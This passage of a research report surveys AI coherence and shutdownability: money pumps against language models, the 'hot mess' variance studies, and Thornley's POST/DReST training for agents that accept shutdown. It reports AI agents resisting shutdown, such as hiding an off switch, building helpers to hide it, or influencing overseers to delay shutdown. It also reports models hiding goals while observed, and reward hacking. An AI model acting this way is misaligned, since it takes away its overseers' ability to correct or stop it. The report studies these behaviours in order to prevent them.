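For the fruit, the index is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. A customer with several cycles is given the average or median of their indexes. In one of Kader's examples, three cycles have indexes of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, which average about 19%.

Computing the average exactly is difficult because there can be so many cycles. With 25 purchases, more than a trillion cycles of ten purchases are possible. Kader instead samples small sets of cycles from which one can construct all the others. For 396 households with inconsistent supermarket purchases, the results were close to those from the 2011 method, which included only cycles of up to four purchases.

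Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, instead calculate the most a trader could make by matching baskets to prices across the whole record of purchases. This is an optimal transport problem, like matching bakeries to cafés at the lowest delivery cost. They prove that this maximum equals the least the customer could have overpaid, whatever her utility function, if her total utility is the sum of what she gets from each purchase. In the fruit example, both amounts are $2.

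The measure also detects waste when choices don't form a cycle. Suppose someone buys two apples at $2 each and, a week later, one apple at $1. Her choices don't contradict each other, because the $1 she spent in the second week could not have bought two apples. But buying one apple in the first week and two in the second would have saved her $1, which the measure counts as waste. She may have had a good reason, such as guests in the first week, so measured waste doesn't prove that she was irrational.

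Both measures need prices, so they can't be applied to GPT-OSS 20B's cycle involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Applying them to a model would require giving it a budget and goods to buy.

### Pumping a language model

There seems to be no published experiment in which someone led a language model through a cycle of paid trades. The example with three rankings shows why the details of such an experiment would matter. Suppose the model holds A, and a seller offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a tiny fee each time and stopping if the model refuses.

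| How the model chooses | Chance that it pays its way back to A |
|---|---|
| Keeps one ranking for all three offers | 0% |
| Picks a ranking at random for each offer | 30% |
| Always gives the answer that most of its rankings favor | 100% |

The same three rankings can therefore make a model either immune to a money pump or certain to be exploited by it. An experimenter should make the offers both in one conversation and in separate ones, because a model may stick to one ranking only when it can see its earlier answers.

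The experimenter would also have to offer the same swaps in reverse, because a model that accepts any polite offer would complete the cycle in both directions. That would show that it is agreeable, but not that its preferences are cyclic. The fee could matter too, since a model that only slightly favors C over A might refuse to pay even one cent to switch.

### Goldstein's argument that language models must be incoherent

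The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that this vulnerability comes from how language models work. When asked to choose between two actions, a model gives the most probable continuation of the text or samples from the likely ones, instead of working out, as an agent would, which action has the higher expected value.

In his example, a model gives a probability of 40% to the ranking A > B > C and 20% each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 60%. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore make choices that form a cycle.

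The same thing can happen when a model states probabilities. Suppose events A and B can't both occur, and the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

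The most probable answers for A and for B don't add up to the most probable answer for "A or B". A model that bets on these answers would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B, and would sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40. Goldstein points out that a sensible person would use the weighted averages, which do add up.

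These examples are correct, but they don't show that every language model must be incoherent. If a model gives one ranking a probability above 50%, its most probable answer always agrees with that ranking, so no cycle can occur. Goldstein replies that training to predict text rewards a model for spreading its probability over many answers. That is a good reason to expect uncertainty about what an arbitrary writer would prefer, but a weaker one for an assistant that developers have trained further to answer in a particular way. The low rate of cycles in the largest models also suggests that their uncertainty is often small.

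Sampling makes incoherence more likely, since even an improbable ranking will sometimes determine the answer. A model that wavers only between the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B always puts A first, so it can't form a cycle of three, and Goldstein overstates the point in saying that any two rankings are enough for one. A seller could still charge the model for swapping B for C and, in a later conversation, C for B.

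A model that predicts the next word can also calculate. It can work out 17 + 25 and put nearly all its probability on 42, or work out which action is best and put nearly all its probability on naming that action. Goldstein argues that a model's answers would be incoherent even if internal beliefs and desires controlled its word probabilities. He assumes that the model remains uncertain about what to say, which is the point in dispute, and that its probabilities for different sentences fit together logically. Giving up the second assumption could make the model's answers coherent, though he expects it would then predict text less accurately.

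Goldstein concedes that a model that can see it has already chosen A over B and B over C within a conversation could, in principle, go on to choose A over C. He compares this to resolute choice and suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, with preferences that disappear when the conversation ends. An agent doing a long task in one conversation could then be coherent even if separate copies of the model make conflicting choices. It might lose that coherence if it replaced its history with a summary that left out its earlier choices.

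Goldstein thinks people might use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that had turned against them, and that short conversations might make those systems easier to exploit. He allows that a system may be consistent within a conversation, but systems capable of posing such a threat would probably keep records of their trades, which could make them consistent across conversations too. Anyone else could also exploit the weakness. Buchanan and Foster warn that if an agent's choices form a cycle, whoever trades with it can extract money from the person it works for.

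## Errors that vary from run to run: the "hot mess" studies

Some researchers look for conflicting goals in a model's mistakes rather than in its choices. A model that fails at a task in the same way ten times may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't want, but if it fails in ten different ways, its failures probably don't serve any one goal.

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a superintelligent machine would single-mindedly pursue one goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, hold conflicting goals, change them and sabotage themselves.

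### A survey of animals, organizations and machines

He tested the idea with the help of 14 acquaintances who had research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence in several ways, such as how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

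Among living creatures, organizations and AI models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein treats this as a pilot study. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have had different ideas of what coherence meant. He also suggests that clever behavior may seem incoherent only because it is harder to follow. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

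Readers raised further doubts in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One said that a person who runs the heater with the window open seems to be in disarray, while a thermostat that does the same and wastes as much heat just seems limited. Another suspected a selection effect among the organizations. If intelligence and coherence both help an organization become well known, a list of well-known organizations can show a trade-off between the two that doesn't exist among organizations in general.

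### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the errors of AI models instead of asking for opinions. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They split a system's average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average.

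| The system answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 every time | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13 equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 14 equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The system that always answers 13 is as inaccurate as the one that wavers between 7 and 13, but its errors are all the same. The variance share is the variance divided by the error. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error, so the questions with the largest errors count most.

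On coding tasks, the target is a program that passes every test. Suppose an agent's programs pass a certain test in a fraction p of runs, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The squared bias is then (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to an error of 1 − p. The variance share of that error is therefore p, so a high share can simply mean that the agent usually passes the test. An agent that passes in 27 of 30 runs has a variance share of 90%, while one that passes in 3 of 30 has a share of 10%.

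### The models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these date from 2025 and are well behind today's best models. There were four groups of tasks:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge
- the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per attempt
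- questions about safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected
- a toy task in which very small models imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a function.

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so some of the variance on these two benchmarks comes from changes in the prompt.

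### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The most robust finding is that the variance share rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by the model's average reasoning length and calculated the share for each group. It rose with length on GPQA and the multiple-choice safety questions, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same share at each length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

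Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length. The longer half had a substantially higher variance share, though it was about as accurate as the shorter half. They found the same when they split SWE-bench runs by number of actions.

This rules out differences in question difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes varied errors. Confusion in a particular run may make a model both reason for longer and answer less predictably. Some questions may also have only one wrong answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long one can. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The share should have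 risen if length itself made errors more varied.

Averaging several answers also lowers the share of error due to variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and did not change the bias. For the system that answers 10 or 14, averaging four answers at a time would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and the share from 50% to 20%. It would not change the error of the system that always answers 13. Averaging is impractical for many agents, because an agent can't send 32 versions of an email and take the average.

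### Does size make models messier?

The results on model size are mixed. On MMLU, the Qwen3 models' variance share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the share for Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest.

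On coding tests, a larger model could have a higher or lower share than a small one. If a small model passes a test in 40% of runs and a larger one passes it in 80%, the share for that test doubles. A test that a model always passes contributes no error, so if the model's only remaining errors are on tests it never passes, its share is zero.

The result was clearer in the toy task, where Hägele and colleagues trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate the search algorithm. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the target, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

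However, the variance here comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. The models always chose the most probable token, so each would follow the same path every time from the same starting point. The smaller models also stopped making progress partway, which reduced their variance and so made them more coherent by this measure.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes cases where larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments size made no difference or made models more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, because greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of three settings. But those two are the toy task and his own survey, and the third, which tested full-sized language models, gave mixed results. The critic seems right here,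 and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and the share of error due to variance as inconsistent.

### Wavering that the measure misses

On tasks with a right answer, the variance share depends only on the final answer in each run. If a model wavers between two wrong answers throughout every run but always submits the same one, its variance share is zero. It is also zero for a Claude model that thrashes between 24 and 48 on the triangle problem and submits 48 every time.

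The measure can also miss stalls. When an agent reached the limit on a SWE-bench task, Hägele and colleagues scored it as if the program's test results had not changed. If an agent repeats one useless action until it reaches the limit in all 30 runs, it therefore fails the same tests each time, and all of its error counts as bias. An agent that writes a repair and then deletes it in every run gets the same score.

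An agent with one stable goal can also have a high variance share because it lacks skill. A beginner at darts who always aims for the bullseye will still scatter darts around it. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent using GLM-5.1, chosen as a mid-range model, attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in only some runs. Those 16 were most likely at the edge of its ability, so there is no need to suppose that its goals changed between runs.

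Rare misbehavior counts as variance even when the agent misbehaves in the same way every time. If an agent does what its developers want in 99% of runs and takes one particular harmful action in the other 1%, variance makes up 99% of its error, by the same arithmetic as for a coding test.

Some variation is harmless. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer to measure bias against, so Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers spread. The spread generally grew with the length of the reasoning, but it can include differences that don't matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs, and that these differences had no significant relationship with success.

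### Two meanings of "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues first called the variance share "incoherence", and much of the criticism concerns that word. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper and its publicity slide between the word's technical and ordinary meanings. Its example is a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand, which makes hardly any errors but is extremely "incoherent" because nearly all of its error is variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly "coherent".

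Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. He thought the nearly perfect model would be good to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. A member of the research team agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

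Once the two meanings are separated, the paper doesn't conflict with the evidence in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have more coherent preferences. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still make mistakes in physics that vary from run to run.

### From test errors to future misalignment

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

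Hägele and colleagues qualify this claim. Bias can arise because a model fails to learn its training objective or because the objective itself was wrong. They believe the objectives in their tasks had no serious faults. Where an objective is faulty, as it was for the circling bicycle agent, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

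*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the experiments can't support conclusions about superintelligent systems. A small model in the toy task misses the target because it can't follow the path, and it has no inclination to end up elsewhere. According to the post, the task therefore provides almost no evidence about powerful systems with the wrong goals. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what the critic meant by distinguishing ability from inclination. He replied that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends in the errors of small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. This is a fair defense of extrapolation in general, but every example in the toy task's training data led toward the right target, so the trend provides little evidence about how models learn wrong ones.

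They also disagree about models that behave well under observation so that they can pursue a hidden goal later. According to the post, the paper assumes this doesn't happen. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That would be true if the model acted on its hidden goal in every test run. While it is behaving well, its only errors are ordinary mistakes, and if it acts on the goal in one run out of a hundred, the resulting error is counted almost entirely as variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge limits on what their method can measure about hidden objectives.

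The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect messy behavior. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule, and almost no dynamical systems act as optimizers of a fixed objective. In a passage written by Claude, the post responds that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since every useful property takes work. The post adds that AI companies are already working hard on systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. He replied that they are trying to reduce errors overall and are making no real effort to change the balance between bias and variance.

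Powerful AI systems could be dangerous even if they turn out to be incoherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observed that humans may be far less coherent than amoebas but routinely destroy them with bleach and soap, often without noticing. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that the US Congress, which was among the least coherent institutions in the survey, would still pursue its aims effectively enough to be a threat if it could achieve almost anything it wanted.

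Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this in 2023, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. For example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50.

### Why the same model gives different answers

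The variance share doesn't identify what developers should fix. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have faulty values. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating each failed run with the relevant information restored just before the mistake, and then with a prompt to seek more information. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest faulty values. The post predicts that lost information explains most failures but reports no experiments. Chen and colleagues' test with missing records supports this prediction for loops, since agents repeated far more actions when a summary left out their last call.

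Even a perfectly coherent agent can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or the agent is indifferent between the options. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to exclude both causes by writing 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both.

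They summarized the groups as an effective number of positions. This number is 1 if all 20 answers agree, about 1.2 if one differs, and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 who it was, it gave the same identity all 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible ones. That version also scored 16 points lower on a school mathematics test, so a general loss of ability may explain part of the difference.

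Graham and colleagues describe *The Hot Mess of AI* as claiming that coherence declines with model size, which overstates its mixed result. They also reanalyzed its raw data and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. Their own low counts don't contradict the paper's finding that the variance share was highest where models reasoned or acted for longest, because they asked short, clear questions. A closer comparison would apply their sorting method to long tasks that have only one reasonable interpretation.

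## Agents designed with gaps in their preferences so that they accept shutdown

Thornley wants to build one kind of incomplete preference into AI systems on purpose, though this report has so far treated inconsistent or incomplete preferences mostly as faults. His agent would have a preferential gap between early and late shutdown, so it would have no reason to try to influence the timing.

### The shutdown problem

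The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that pursues its goals well but doesn't stop people from switching it off. Most goals are easier for an agent to reach while it is running. A robot whose goal is to pack boxes will pack more of them if nobody switches it off at noon, so it has a reason to hide the switch, even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

One fix would be to make the robot value both outcomes equally, for example by giving it a bonus for stopping at noon. But if its preferences are complete, this works only when the two values match exactly. If the robot gets one extra box in the afternoon, it prefers the later shutdown and hides the switch, and if it gets the extra box in the morning instead, it prefers the earlier shutdown and may misbehave to get itself switched off.

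Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that the theorems behind this worry assume complete preferences, and they propose training agents with incomplete preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between two options still prefers neither when one is slightly improved, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved one.

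### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters from its start until its shutdown. Thornley's condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. The robot prefers packing 30 boxes before a six o'clock shutdown to packing 20 before then. It has no preference between either of these and packing 10 before a noon shutdown, and adding more boxes to any option would not create one.

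"Preference" here describes a pattern of choice. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. This seems to imply that the robot would choose at random whether to hide the switch, which would be a poor safety measure.

Thornley answers that real actions hardly ever make the shutdown time certain. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its owner might let it run until six anyway, and if it hides the switch, she might find it. Each action leaves both times possible and changes only how likely they are.

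| Action | Boxes if shutdown comes at noon | Boxes if shutdown comes at six | Chance of noon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 30 | 90% | 12 |
| Hide the switch | 8 | 28 | 10% | 26 |

A robot that maximizes the average number of boxes it packs hides the switch. A POST robot compares the actions separately for each possible shutdown date. Hiding the switch takes time away from packing, so it would pack two fewer boxes whichever date the shutdown comes. Hiding the switch also changes the odds of the two dates, but the robot doesn't prefer either date, so it always leaves the switch alone.

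The last step also assumes, beyond POST, that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. Thornley compares this to a shop that spins a wheel to choose your free ice cream. If you have no preference among the flavors, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. He calls an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to shift the odds between shutdown dates.

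Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the robot should spend the morning repairing a conveyor belt, which would mean fewer boxes by noon but more by six. Thornley proves that under some further conditions, the agent gives each date a fixed weight and maximizes the weighted total. It behaves like someone who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. Such a person can still make long-term investments, and the robot can likewise repair the belt if the later date has enough weight.

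### The price of ignoring the date

An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down may also take foolish risks, like a person who believes they can't affect when they will die. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it then earns another $100 unless it is shut down first. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. Stealing makes $1 more whenever the shutdown comes, so a neutral agent steals. It makes $3 on average, whereas honest work would have made it $100.

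In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who notes that he will be richer if he hasn't paid, whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad concludes that POST gives up a lot of performance for safety, since people often want an agent to keep itself running so it can do more good.

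Thornley accepts that neutral agents are reckless in this way. He replies that these agents still let people shut them down, and developers can then retrain them to dislike stealing. That is a reasonable answer when the first mistake is small, but it doesn't help if the agent does serious damage before anyone shuts it down.

There are also situations in which a neutral agent would resist shutdown. Suppose a coin toss decides how a robot's day will go.

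- Heads (50%): it runs until six and earns 2.
- Tails, with shutdown at noon (40%): it earns 2.
- Tails, with shutdown at six (10%): it earns 5.

If the shutdown comes at six, the robot earns 2.5 on average. Before the toss, it could build a helper that hides the switch after tails, which would swap the 40% and the 10%. The average for six o'clock would rise to 3.3, and the average for noon would stay at 2. A neutral agent would build the helper if it were free, but not if it cost 1, because both averages would then be lower than without the helper. Thornley expects such arrangements to cost enough to prevent most of these cases, and expects an agent to choose the cheapest version, which is unlikely to be well hidden.

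Whether preference gaps are worth their drawbacks depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad doubts that the theorems show much about that likelihood, because they leave out what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares at all about people's wishes has a reason to comply. But Thornley intends POST for agents whose goals have turned out badly, and those agents may not care about people's wishes.

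### Training an agent to vary the length of its runs

Thornley and colleagues train agents to satisfy POST with a reward called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same short game many times and can't tell the rounds apart. It earns less for a round if many earlier rounds had the same length. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ<sup>N − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m,

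where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds with the length the agent has now chosen, i is the number of the current round, and k is the number of possible lengths. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a round of that length, puts short and long rounds on the same scale.

Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.9. In the second round, the agent's reward is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats the length of the first round and by about 1.05 if it changes. The agent would earn most by alternating, but it doesn't know which round it is in, so it can only choose a probability p of playing a long round. The chance that the two rounds differ is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The best policy is therefore to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in a round of that length. Thornley and colleagues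 prove the same result for longer series and more lengths.

### Tests in small grids

In Thornley and colleagues' main experiment, an agent moved around a grid and collected coins. A round lasted four moves, or eight if the agent stepped on a button. The agent could do best by taking a coin worth 2 in a short round and one worth 3 in a long round. The team trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for about 131,000 rounds.

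They scored the agents on "neutrality" and "usefulness". Neutrality measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between the lengths. With two lengths, it is 0 for an agent that always picks the same one and 1 for an agent that picks each with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in grids not used in training.

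| Experiment | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grid, simple learner | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| One grid, simple learner | DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Unseen grids, PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Unseen grids, PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Unseen grids, A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Unseen grids, A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An agent with a neutrality of 0.20 picks one round length about 97% of the time. The DReST agents kept choosing fairly randomly in new grids with different coins. This suggests a gap in their preferences rather than indifference, since an indifferent agent would respond to any change in what the longer round offered. They also collected a larger share of the coins in these grids than the ordinary agents, though the ordinary agents had done better in training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting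 its training grids too closely.

These usefulness scores don't address Thorstad's objection, because they compare what each agent collected only with the most it could have collected in a round of the length it chose. An agent that takes 2 coins out of 2 in a short round gets the maximum score, even if it could have pressed the button and taken 1,000.

Designers of more capable agents often won't know m, the most an agent could achieve in a run of a given length. When Thornley and colleagues left m out of the formula, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the coin for one length was worth between a tenth and ten times the coin for the other. A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time, so at the extremes of that range the agents still chose somewhat randomly but strongly favored one length.

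### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DReST. They then gave it 100 questions in which it could get a higher expected reward by delaying its shutdown through influencing a human overseer. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward. But 47% is close to a coin toss, so the training may only have made the model more random.

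The newer version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests this better, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 questions that offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Both models learned to choose the good short run and the good long run almost equally often.

The researchers then asked the model 500 questions of a kind it had not seen in training. As in the robot's choice about the switch, the model could accept a lower score for each possible shutdown date to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its average score.

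| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Questions where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Added randomness alone would have moved these probabilities toward 50%, but Qwen's went past 50% and Llama's moved further from it. This is evidence for Thornley's prediction that training on choices between certain dates carries over to choices between odds. The effect is incomplete, because a model that samples its answers would still pay in about a quarter of cases, when a neutral agent would never pay.

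Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, and favored it when it improved the score for every date, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown, which is simpler than learning neutrality. People worried about agents resisting shutdown might welcome that, but it makes Llama's results weaker support for the theory.

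### Would such an agent dither or undo its work?

An agent that decided at random at every step whether to head for the button could walk toward it, turn back and set out again. DReST discourages this because an agent that wastes steps collects fewer coins, however long the round lasts. In the single-grid experiment, the DReST agents collected 90% of the available coin value and the ordinary agents 94%, so the DReST agents can't have wandered much more than the ordinary ones.

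Outside such grids, Thornley expects the trained agent to rarely face a choice that the gap in its preferences leaves unsettled. If every action leaves every shutdown date possible, the agent compares actions by its fixed weights, which rank all of them. The gap still matters in training, where it leads the agent to ignore the odds of each date. Thornley's rule against taking an option worse than one already refused blocks the money pump against incomplete preferences.

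The one exception is that a neutral agent might switch back and forth between delaying shutdown and cancelling the delay if both were free, because it would have no reason to prefer either. An onlooker might mistake this oscillation for a struggle over whether to stay on. A small charge for each change should end it, because the agent won't pay to move the shutdown date in either direction.

### Committees whose members have vetoes

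The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once saw preference gaps as a normal feature of sensible agents. *Why Not Subagents?* quotes the opening of his earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, which describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, mushroom or anchovy, rather than swap it for the other. No ranking of toppings explains this behavior, but nobody can exploit it to take the agent's money.

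A committee behaves this way if its members each have coherent preferences and can veto any change they don't like. It can't return to an option it gave up, because every change it accepts is an improvement for every member. Wentworth used markets as an example, since a trade needs the consent of both sides.

A committee of subagents can stall, however. A reader of *Why Subagents?* asked whether designers could use this by giving one subagent in an AI a veto over any plan that keeps people from using the off switch. The reply was that this subagent would itself have to want not to interfere with the switch, so designers would still need to know how to build something with that goal.

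### Would the members bargain the gaps away?

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he argues that members with vetoes would do better by making a contract. His example is John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance to give up their vetoes.

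The agreement has to be balanced. Suppose over 100 evenings they start with mushroom 50 times and anchovy 50 times. On 40 of the mushroom evenings someone offers them anchovy, and on 20 of the anchovy evenings someone offers them pepperoni. If both always gave up their vetoes, they would end up with 20 more anchovy pizzas, which John dislikes. So they toss a coin whenever someone offers them anchovy, and John gives up his veto only half the time. Now 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The amount of anchovy is unchanged, and 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni. John and David each gain 20 units of utility.

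The post argues that members can always find such a deal when they all prefer one option to another and the committee has a preference gap between each of those and a third option. The committee therefore has a reason to keep making deals until it has a single ranking. The post dismisses the idea of using such gaps for shutdown ("So much for that idea"), and POST creates gaps of exactly this kind.

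The post lists several weak points in its argument. It assumes that the members consider only the next swap when they trade but look far ahead when they sign the contract, and that they agree about which offers are likely. A commenter added that contracts can be expensive, and that economists have proved that traders with private information can't always reach deals that would benefit both sides. Private information seems less of an obstacle inside a single agent, whose parts may have little to hide from each other.

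Another objection is that an agent with gaps need not be a committee. It might have a gap because it lacks information or hasn't finished thinking, and then it has no members who could bargain.

Sami Petersen gave a more general reply, using an agent that judges whole plans from the start, rejects a plan if it prefers another available one, and keeps to the plan it picks. He proved that no other course of action would predictably leave this agent better off by its own standards, however complicated its choices. He concludes that the agent has no reason to commit itself to a fuller ranking. Refuting him would require showing that the agent itself prefers the commitment, not just that its imagined members do.

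Petersen's reply seems right about agents that plan. John and David lose out because they judge each offer on its own. A planner that has mushroom and expects offers of anchovy and then pepperoni will accept both, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It gets the benefit of the contract without changing its preferences, and can keep its gaps wherever closing them would gain nothing. But an onlooker who saw it accept anchovy might conclude that the gap had closed.

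A commenter on Petersen's work suggested treating Thornley's agent as a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time, each caring only about what happens if shutdown comes at that time. In the box-packing example, the noon member and the six o'clock member both vote to leave the switch alone. They disagree about repairing the conveyor belt, but could settle that by agreeing on how much weight each time gets. Thornley's fixed weights are a bargain of this kind, and they leave the agent neutral. A member that cares only about how well things go given its own shutdown time gains nothing by making that time more likely, so the contract argument is a threat to shutdown only if the members also want their own times to come about.

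### What the proposal still needs

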